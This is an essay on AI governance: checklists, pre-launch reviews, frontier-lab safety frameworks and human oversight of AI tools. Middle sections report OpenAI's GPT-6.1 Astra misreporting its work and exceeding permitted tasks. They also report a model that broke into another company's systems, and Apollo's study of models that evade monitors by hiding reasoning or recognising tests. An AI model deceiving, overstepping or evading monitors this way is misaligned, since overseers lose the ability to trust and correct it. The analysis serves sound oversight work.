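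Neither of these tests whether an AI checklist changes what people build, buy or refuse to launch, and the surgical results give good reason not to assume it does. The same caution applies to impact assessments. Urbach and colleagues want hospitals to test safety measures in randomised trials, including ones that introduce a change to different sites in stages. A company with a dozen AI teams could similarly give its checklist to a few teams at a time, in random order, and count the faults that reach users.

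AI checklists are also at a disadvantage because many of their items don't name a step to carry out. The surgical checklist includes steps that doctors already knew to be effective. In research that Haynes and colleagues cite, for example, giving antibiotics at the right time cut wound infections by between 33% and 88%. A checklist can spread that benefit to patients who would otherwise have missed the step.

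### Rewriting "bias has been considered"

Suppose the insurer's checklist for launching a new version of its claims tool includes the item "bias has been considered". A developer who thought only briefly about bias can tick it as honestly as one who spent a week testing for it. No auditor could show that either tick was false, because the item doesn't specify what the developer must have done.

The insurer could replace it with this:

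> Before release, the developer ran this version on the 2,000 valid claims in the fairness test set, half of them from policyholders aged 65 or over. The rates at which the tool wrongly refused claims from the two age groups differed by no more than two percentage points, or the head of claims signed an exception. The linked file contains the dated results and the version number.

The independent reviewer can now detect a false tick. She can open the file and find that it is empty, is dated after the release, or contains results from an older version. If she doubts the figures, she can rerun the test.

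The number of claims matters as much as the limit. If the tool wrongly refuses 3% of valid claims in both groups, chance alone will produce a gap of more than two points in less than 1% of tests. With only 100 claims from each group, it would produce one in about 30% of tests. Developers would soon learn to dismiss the failures, and the head of claims would start signing exceptions without reading them.

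The new item is much narrower than the old one. A truthful tick shows that the tool made wrong refusals at similar rates for two age groups on a set of past claims. The tool might still refuse more claims from people who write poor English, because their descriptions of the damage are short. Deciding which groups to test takes judgement, so it belongs in the impact assessment, where the team has to give reasons. The checklist can then confirm that the developer ran the tests the team chose.

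### Symbolic compliance

Critics say checklists lead to symbolic compliance, which means performing the visible form of a duty without its substance. The Copenhagen records support this criticism, as do the results from Ontario, where the government published each hospital's completion rate and nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Managers could show the public those figures, but publishing them gave nobody a reason to find out how teams were using the list.

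Repetition probably makes the problem worse. If two clerks check 84 claims a day between them and each claim has five boxes, each clerk makes 210 ticks a day. She is unlikely to think about many of them. The claims software could record which documents she opened, so that she only has to answer the questions that need her judgement.

The best reply to the critics is that when a tick is tied to evidence, somebody can test whether it is true. Without the rewritten item, a developer who skips the fairness test may only have forgotten it, and perhaps nobody will notice. The rewritten item requires him to run the test, admit that he didn't, or make a specific false statement under his own name. COSO's guidance on generative AI similarly pairs each of eight types of AI use with sample metrics that can serve both for daily monitoring and as audit evidence. This works only if somebody opens the linked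 file, so the insurer also has to check a sample of completed forms.

This approach suits AI work better than surgery, because software tests produce files, whereas a spoken warning leaves no trace unless someone is recording. But the insurer may keep only the items that produce files and drop the conversation, which Leape considers the real point of the surgical checklist. To keep that conversation, the head of claims could bring the developer, the system owner and a clerk together for ten minutes before each launch and ask each, starting with the most junior, what would make them delay it. A written list of their objections, with her answer to each, would give the reviewer something to check, while a box marked "discussion held" would add little.

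## When does a review change a decision?

The objections that the insurer's staff raise before a launch do little good if nobody has to deal with them. In a review, someone other than the proposer examines the proposal and the evidence for it, and the decision-maker must then respond to the findings. The review has changed the decision if the organisation alters, delays or drops the proposed launch as a result.

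### One review from start to finish

Suppose the head of claims wants the tool to pay claims under €300 immediately, without a clerk's check, whenever it recommends paying them in full. About 12,000 of the insurer's 50,000 claims a year would qualify. At ten minutes each, this would save 2,000 hours of checking, which is more than one clerk works in a year.

At intake, the system owner files a request stating what will change, which claims it covers and who could lose by it. Somebody then decides how thorough the review should be, a step called triage. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, bases this decision on materiality, which combines how much of a bank's business depends on a model with how important the model's purpose is. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes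 that would make it material.

If the average payment is €200, the tool would pay out €2.4 million a year without a human check, yet the system owner could argue that automatic payment is low-risk because no payment reaches €300. The independent reviewer should do the triage herself, or at least be able to change the result, because a mistake in triage can cancel every later step. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model that broke into another AI company's systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

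The system owner's evidence is a test on 1,000 past claims, in which the tool agreed with the clerk 98% of the time. The reviewer notices that the test treats the clerk's decision as the right answer. If the clerks were approving claims without reading them, their agreement with the tool is very weak evidence that it works. She asks two experienced clerks to decide 500 of the claims from scratch, without seeing the tool's recommendation. They conclude that the insurer should not have paid 30 of them in full. At that rate, the tool would make 720 wrong payments a year, while the board allows only 500 wrong decisions across all claims.

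Most of the mistakes were in claims without an itemised invoice. Of the 500 claims, 300 had an invoice, and three of the mistakes were among them. The other 27 were among the 200 claims that had just a photograph and a description. The head of claims therefore approves automatic payment only for claims with an invoice, about 7,200 a year. At a 1% error rate, that means about 72 wrong payments a year.

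A sample of 300 with three mistakes is small enough that the true error rate could plausibly be nearly 3%, or about 200 wrong payments a year. The approval is therefore conditional, covering one version of the tool and ending after six months. Each month the reviewer rechecks 100 automatic payments, and if more than three are wrong, the system owner must switch off automatic payments. If the true error rate is 1%, more than three would be wrong by chance in about one month in 50. After six months, the reviewer reports the results and whether everyone kept to the conditions, and the head of claims decides again.

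Sometimes an organisation can't wait for a full review. After a storm, claims might triple, and policyholders might need money for repairs that week. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have to use a model before validating it (testing whether it works as expected and where it fails). In that case, it advises the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations, and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The insurer could permit automatic payments of up to €100 for only two weeks, because an emergency permission with no end date could easily become routine.

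The insurer can check whether its reviews change anything by keeping each proposal as first submitted and comparing it with what went live. Here the review removed 4,800 claims from the plan and added a rule for stopping. The comparison is a better measure than the number of completed reviews, but a reviewer could demand trivial changes to look useful. A system owner who expects hard questions may also fix the test before submitting it, so the review would appear to have changed nothing.

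### Advice, approval and veto

The reviewer in this example only gave advice, so the head of claims could have read her figures and gone ahead with all 12,000 claims. If the insurer had required the reviewer's approval, automatic payments couldn't have started until she gave it. If she had held a veto, she could have stopped the payments, but they would have started if she had done nothing.

Whether a reviewer must approve proposals or can only veto them matters most when she is overworked. Suppose she receives 30 proposals and has time to read ten. If each needs her approval, the other 20 wait and their owners complain. If she has only a veto, those 20 go ahead unread and probably nobody complains. An organisation that wants caution should therefore require approval for its riskiest uses. It should also pay for enough reviewers to prevent a queue, because managers would use a queue as a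 reason to abolish the rule.

Advice can still affect a decision if it is awkward to reject. The insurer could require the head of claims to send written reasons to the board whenever she overrules the reviewer. That would be useful here because she both wants the savings and makes the decision. The insurer could also take the decision away from her for any proposal that would break the board's own limit on wrong decisions.

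### Effective challenge

Bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for a review that can bring about changes. The Federal Reserve describes it as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed.

If the insurer's reviewer lacked expertise, she might ask whether 1,000 claims was a large enough sample and accept the 98% figure. She wouldn't realise that clerks' approvals are a poor standard for judging accuracy. Her report might be long and careful but deal mostly with missing signatures and unclear headings.

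A reviewer who isn't independent may see the problem but understate it. She would have to criticise her own work if she helped to design the test, and she would lose money by finding fault if her bonus depended on the savings. She could describe the flaw as "an opportunity to strengthen future testing", which is true but gives nobody a reason to delay the launch.

If the reviewer lacks standing, she might report the 6% error rate on page 14 of her review, and the payments would still start on Monday. She needs access to the board and a rule that delays the launch until someone has answered each serious finding in writing. A quick way to check her standing is to ask when she last stopped or changed something a senior manager wanted.

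It can be hard to find one person with expertise, independence and standing. An outside consultant may be expert and independent but leave before anyone acts on the report. A respected senior colleague may have expertise and standing but be a friend of the person who built the system. A company can combine these qualities by having the consultant examine the evidence and the colleague make sure that management responds.

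A separate review department doesn't guarantee effective challenge. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on the reviewers' position in the organisation. Regulators expect its guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. A company can reasonably apply the idea of effective challenge to a language model, but the guidance is professional judgement about banking models and doesn't prove that the three qualities make AI reviews work.

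### Who decides at the companies that build frontier models

Frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable AI models, have to review systems they are also racing to sell. OpenAI separates advice from approval. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff test each covered model before release and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company.

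If a model crosses a capability threshold, the group also assesses a report on the safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a more limited release. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The group therefore only advises on releases, but it does decide whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It also decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Its members probably have the expertise and standing for effective challenge. Their independence is more doubtful, since they lead the company whose product they review. The framework also commits them to keeping their recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive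 as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The board is arguably more independent. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) describes the original design, in which leadership made the decisions and the board could veto them. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* later reported that OpenAI was making the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria. This power to delay is also a form of veto, so it helps only if the committee learns about a problem in time and is willing to act.

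In November 2026, OpenAI described three stages through which its models pass, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review to reach the next stage:

- During research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments, and rely mainly on that isolation and on monitoring.
- Before employees use it for practical work, staff test whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. 日本時事新聞 reports that some tests replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model behaves.
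- Before public release, staff run more safety tests, including automated attacks, and outsiders test the most capable models. Staff also look again at the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model.

The last of these steps uses follow-up sensibly, because problems found in one stage become evidence in the next. But OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a company could skip both and still claim to have followed that sentence. The 2025 framework is firmer, since it requires a report to the group before the release of any model it covers. The looser wording matters most for decisions outside that framework, such as whether employees may start using a model that doesn't seem to be a large advance.

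*All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a summary on the forum LessWrong that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes similar arrangements at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The company names three councils only as examples, so outsiders can't tell which body must approve a plan. Anthropic's policy at the time sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Escalation gives these bodies a chance to intervene, but they can only advise unless they have the power to stop a release.

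A strict review has limited value if the company can change the standard. In 2025, OpenAI said it would halt further development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached it, paused some of its work, and began rewriting the framework. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

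OpenAI was writing the new rules while its own model was waiting to be assessed under them. The new rules may well be stricter, and rules should change when they no longer fit the technology. The 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

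Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing independence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers' policies by the AI evaluator METR, found that all three said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. In November 2026, four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) signed agreements with OpenAI to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

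Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a deletion affects its conclusions. But it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access it needs for a particular study. This is useful, but an assessor can't easily investigate a problem that nobody thought to include in the study. The assessors can publish criticism, but that won't by itself stop a release.

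### Safety cases

A reviewer who receives only test results still has to work out what they show. A safety case spells out that reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release, and suggested that they could also inform decisions about internal use.

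The insurer's safety case would start by asserting that automatic payment of invoiced claims under €300 will cause no more than 200 wrong payments a year. It would then break this into smaller assertions that a reviewer can challenge separately: the tool is wrong on less than 3% of such claims; the software reliably recognises which claims have an invoice; and if the error rate rises, the monthly recheck will show it and the system owner will switch the payments off. Test results support the first of these, but the second needs a different test, which nobody has run. The reviewer might never have noticed the missing test without the safety case.

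Apollo's study at OpenAI has a similar structure. To judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers, Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim covers a possible gap in another. For example, a model might behave well in tests because it has learned to recognise them, so its record in real use also matters. But the four claims could also fail together. If the model can hide its reasoning, monitors may miss attempts during internal use, and the clean record would be misleading.

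OpenAI says it has begun using safety cases, and its *Safety Systems* page lists initial guidelines for applying them to training. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. The main danger is that the people who want approval usually write the case. They will naturally look for evidence that supports it, and a well-organised argument can make a weak conclusion more persuasive. The reviewer should therefore ask what evidence would prove each claim false, and whether anyone has looked for it.

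### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do without checking with the user.

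Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, which earlier models sometimes gave up on too soon. Developers want an agent that keeps going when it meets obstacles, but the same persistence can lead it to use outside tools or services when that is unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for later versions. The company plans to look for the cause of the problem and then use further training to reward the right behaviour.

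This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at a frontier developer, even a scheduled one. It is weaker evidence for the review structure described above. These accounts describe the decision as the company's, not as that of the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny after a summer of incidents, and might have decided differently a year earlier. It also had a commercial reason to hold the agent back, because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A harder test of the review would be a model that customers want and that only the reviewers consider too dangerous.

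### The dispute over the preparedness team

At OpenAI, the preparedness team gathered evidence for these decisions by assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks, and it designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

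The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks. Constantin's article argued that, as a result, no single team had an overview of all of them. OpenAI replied that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, an earlier Turkish newspaper report on a wider reorganisation in July, said OpenAI was also keeping the post of head of preparedness.

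The effect on reviews matters more than whether this is called disbanding a team. Specialists who work beside the developers may find problems sooner, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the July changes would give safety engineers a say earlier in development and launch decisions. But the changes also put the safety department under an executive responsible for both research and safety, which could make it harder for safety staff to oppose a research project their boss supports. Dividing the work by subject also risks each specialist finding a model acceptable while nobody considers how its abilities combine. A model that is good at both hacking and working alone for long periods may be more dangerous than either ability suggests. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could catch such a combination, but only if one of them has the job of looking for it.

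### When an approval goes stale

An approval is a judgement about a particular system in a particular use. Four months after the insurer starts automatic payments, its sales team begins selling policies to landlords, many of whom have their own repair firms. Their claims arrive with itemised invoices and qualify for automatic payment. The tool and its settings haven't changed, but the reviewer's test contained no invoices written by the claimant. The Federal Reserve warns that a sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if an organisation misapplies it. It advises organisations to analyse a new use and review whether existing controls are still adequate before extending a model to it.

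The people who notice a change of use are often not the people who know what the approval covered. The sales team has probably never read it. The insurer should therefore write the triggers for a new review into the approval and send them to everyone who could set one off. OpenAI has published triggers in its Preparedness Framework and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties. They can be compared with the insurer's:

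| What changes | At the insurer | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The use | Landlords start to claim | Customers gain a way to modify the model |
| The system | The vendor updates the tool | Further training materially changes its capabilities |
| The evidence | A recheck finds more than three wrong payments | A serious incident occurs |
| The date | Six months pass | Six months pass since the last check on whether to update the model's report |

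OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This is good practice for any organisation, because reviewers can name those conditions more easily while the argument is fresh than a year later.

New evidence can also reopen a review before release. After further tests on Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold for hacking and required stronger safeguards.

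The six-month check has exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but planned releases can be delayed or cancelled. If OpenAI had skipped a check in September because GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, it would have lost its reason for skipping the check when it shelved the model. A skipped check should therefore have a new date that doesn't depend on the launch.

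Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies across the industry demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the perplexity limit, and the other tests OpenAI wants to use would have to detect the change. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

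A series of small changes can avoid review if the rule measures only the latest change. Suppose the insurer requires a new review whenever someone raises the €300 limit by more than 20%. The system owner could raise it to €360, then €432, then €518, without a review. If the rule instead compared each new limit with the €300 that the head of claims originally approved, the second increase would require a review.

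## How can an organisation tell whether a human overseer is really checking?

Once the insurer approves a tool, it relies on its clerks to catch the remaining mistakes in each claim. An obvious way to check this is the overrule rate, the share of recommendations the clerks reject.

An overrule rate close to the tool's error rate doesn't show that the clerks are really checking. Suppose the tool is wrong 4% of the time, or 2,000 times a year, and the clerks overrule 3% of its recommendations, or 1,500. If every overrule is right, they catch 75% of the errors, which just meets the board's limit. But if they pick the 1,500 at random, only 4% of those, or 60, will be errors, and the other 1,440 will be good recommendations.

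| What the clerks do | Overrules | Errors caught | Good recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Overrule at random | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 | 3,380 |
| Overrule only real errors | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 500 |

The last two rows have the same overrule rate, but random overruling leaves the insurer worse off than having no clerks. A clerk whose manager has told her to disagree more often could end up overruling almost at random. Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This discourages rubber-stamping, but a clerk can also comply by overruling correct decisions.

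Researchers have the same problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong.

### What an overseer needs

Before testing the clerk, the insurer should make sure she has a fair chance of passing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness and an action that is practical at the time. The framework came out of a seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and other fields, and is a reasoned proposal rather than an experimental result.

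The clerk therefore needs the documents, the authority to overrule the tool, and enough time. At ten minutes a claim, that means at most 42 claims a day. She also needs competence, which the insurer can check by having her settle a set of past claims without the tool. Two other needs are easier to overlook: somebody has to tell her later which of her decisions were wrong, and she mustn't lose money or a good appraisal for overruling the tool.

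Managers can easily penalise overruling by accident. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the clerk's bonus depends on how many claims she closes, and overruling the AI takes longer than approving its output, each mistake she catches reduces her bonus.

### Automation bias and rare errors

A clerk with good working conditions can still miss errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, for example by refusing a valid claim because the tool recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the tool didn't flag, such as an altered invoice.

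Small amounts of effort affect how often people correct a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The insurer's process also makes correction take extra effort, because its clerk can approve with a click but has to write a reason if she overrules.

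The rarity of errors is a separate difficulty because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, this happens partly because people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less inclined to report a target.

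Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. Breast screening is particularly hard because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have cancer, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

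These are all visual tasks, unlike comparing an invoice with a price list, so the clerk may not miss four times as many errors. But she faces a similar problem. At 42 claims a day, she sees only one or two wrong recommendations, and nearly everything else suggests that the tool can be trusted. People rely on a system more each time it works, and serious failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the resulting gap between actual and justified reliance "calibration debt".

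Improving an AI tool can make clerks worse at catching its errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the argument that organisations use AI only where it performs well, which makes its errors hard for overseers to detect. Suppose the vendor halves the tool's errors to 1,000 a year, and the clerks, who now each see fewer than one a day, catch 50% of them instead of 75%. The insurer would still make 500 wrong decisions a year.

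### Green's argument and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Second, the promise of a human check makes a faulty system look acceptable, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have fixed or rejected.

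Part of his evidence comes from American courts, where judges use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. Judges often overrule the algorithm, but in many of these cases they detain someone it recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), showing participants a risk score didn't make their decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity.

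Green also describes how the promise of oversight shifts blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

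Gaube and colleagues accept much of this, including that oversight can create an illusion of control. They propose designing oversight better and no longer expecting one person to do all of it. Developers who watch for trends over weeks and compliance staff who can order changes would support an overseer who sees one case at a time. They tried their template on four uses of AI, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two overseers might each leave the work to the other. This is useful, but it doesn't show that either overseer would catch more errors.

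A second reply is that some decisions need human judgement despite its faults. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green largely agrees, and would leave people in charge of decisions that require a lot of discretion. But someone who decides hard cases well may still be bad at catching a machine's mistakes.

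A better objection is that Green's evidence relies heavily on prediction tasks. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but the clerk can open a photograph and see whether the bumper is cracked. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Oversight probably works better where the overseer can check the answer, so it is more promising for invoices than for parole decisions.

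None of these replies refutes Green's practical proposal. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to show beforehand that its overseers can do what it expects of them, and to get public approval. His proposal is often mistaken for a call to remove people from decisions. The insurer could show that its clerks can do what it expects by testing them before launch. If they caught fewer than three in four of the tool's errors, it would need better conditions for the clerks or a better tool.

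### Two recent experiments

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI systems that recommended whom to hire or lend to. They then showed 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany 12 pairs of these participants and asked them to choose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

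About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the people using it that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

This warning didn't make participants more sceptical, since they were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The AI still affected whom participants chose. Participants without an AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led participants to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

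These overseers would have seemed very independent to anyone who judged them by their overrule rate. The researchers call their behaviour algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

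Participants earned about €5 on average, and people might take more care when a real job or loan is at stake. But interviews with 13 participants suggest that a real workplace could also make things worse. The interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that nobody told them whether past decisions had been right.

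*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw advice that contradicted their answer, and could then change it. One group switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0% of the time, and the other 3.9%. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

Participants decided before they saw the advice, which may have made them more likely to stick to their answers. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss what an AI fails to flag. Still, both experiments suggest that an organisation should look for overseers who ignore good advice as well as those who accept everything.

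### Ways to make checking more likely

A workload limit is the simplest mechanism. The insurer's software could stop sending a clerk new claims once she has received 42 in a day. Green said in the Financial Times that overseers in online moderation also have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). The limit gives the clerk time to read the claims but doesn't make her read them. Locking the "approve" button for two minutes probably wouldn't either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes research that tested seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. One was forcing people to respond more slowly, which didn't help them find rare targets.

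The clerk could instead decide each claim before seeing the tool's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Green also considers it promising. But she then has to do the whole job herself, so the tool saves little time. The insurer could hide the recommendation on a random tenth of claims, or 5,000 a year, of which about 200 would have a wrong recommendation. The software would record her first decision, show her the recommendation, and record her final decision. The insurer could then count how often she gives up a right decision for a wrong recommendation, which directly measures automation bias, and how often she gives up a wrong decision for a right recommendation, which shows how much the tool helps her. She may take more care when she knows the recommendation is hidden, so these figures could make her look better than she usually is.

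Written reasons can make the clerk look at the evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that overseers justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each overrule, but Green says researchers still need to evaluate this. The requirement could easily backfire, because it makes disagreeing with the tool harder than agreeing. A fairer rule would require the clerk to cite one fact from the documents whether she agrees or disagrees, such as "photo 3 shows the cracked bumper on line 2 of the invoice". If she had to write 42 of these a day, she would soon start pasting old ones, so the insurer should apply the rule only to refusals and large payments.

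The case for rotation is more indirect. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. The insurer could have each clerk settle claims without the tool one day a week, which would break up the monitoring and keep the clerk in practice.

A second reader helps most when the two people work separately. Having two people search together was another remedy that failed. A second clerk who can see the first clerk's decision may defer to it, just as the first deferred to the tool.

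### Seeded cases

None of these mechanisms measures what share of errors the insurer's clerks catch. The insurer can measure this most directly with seeded cases, which are cases with known right answers placed among the real work.

Airports have for years tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the system makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and produces a hit rate, the share of projected threats that a screener detects. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening.

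At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies elsewhere found rates of about 80% to 90%. It is less certain that seeding makes people better at finding real threats. Of the seven remedies in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The insurer should therefore use seeded cases mainly to measure its clerks' performance, and not count on them to make the clerks more attentive.

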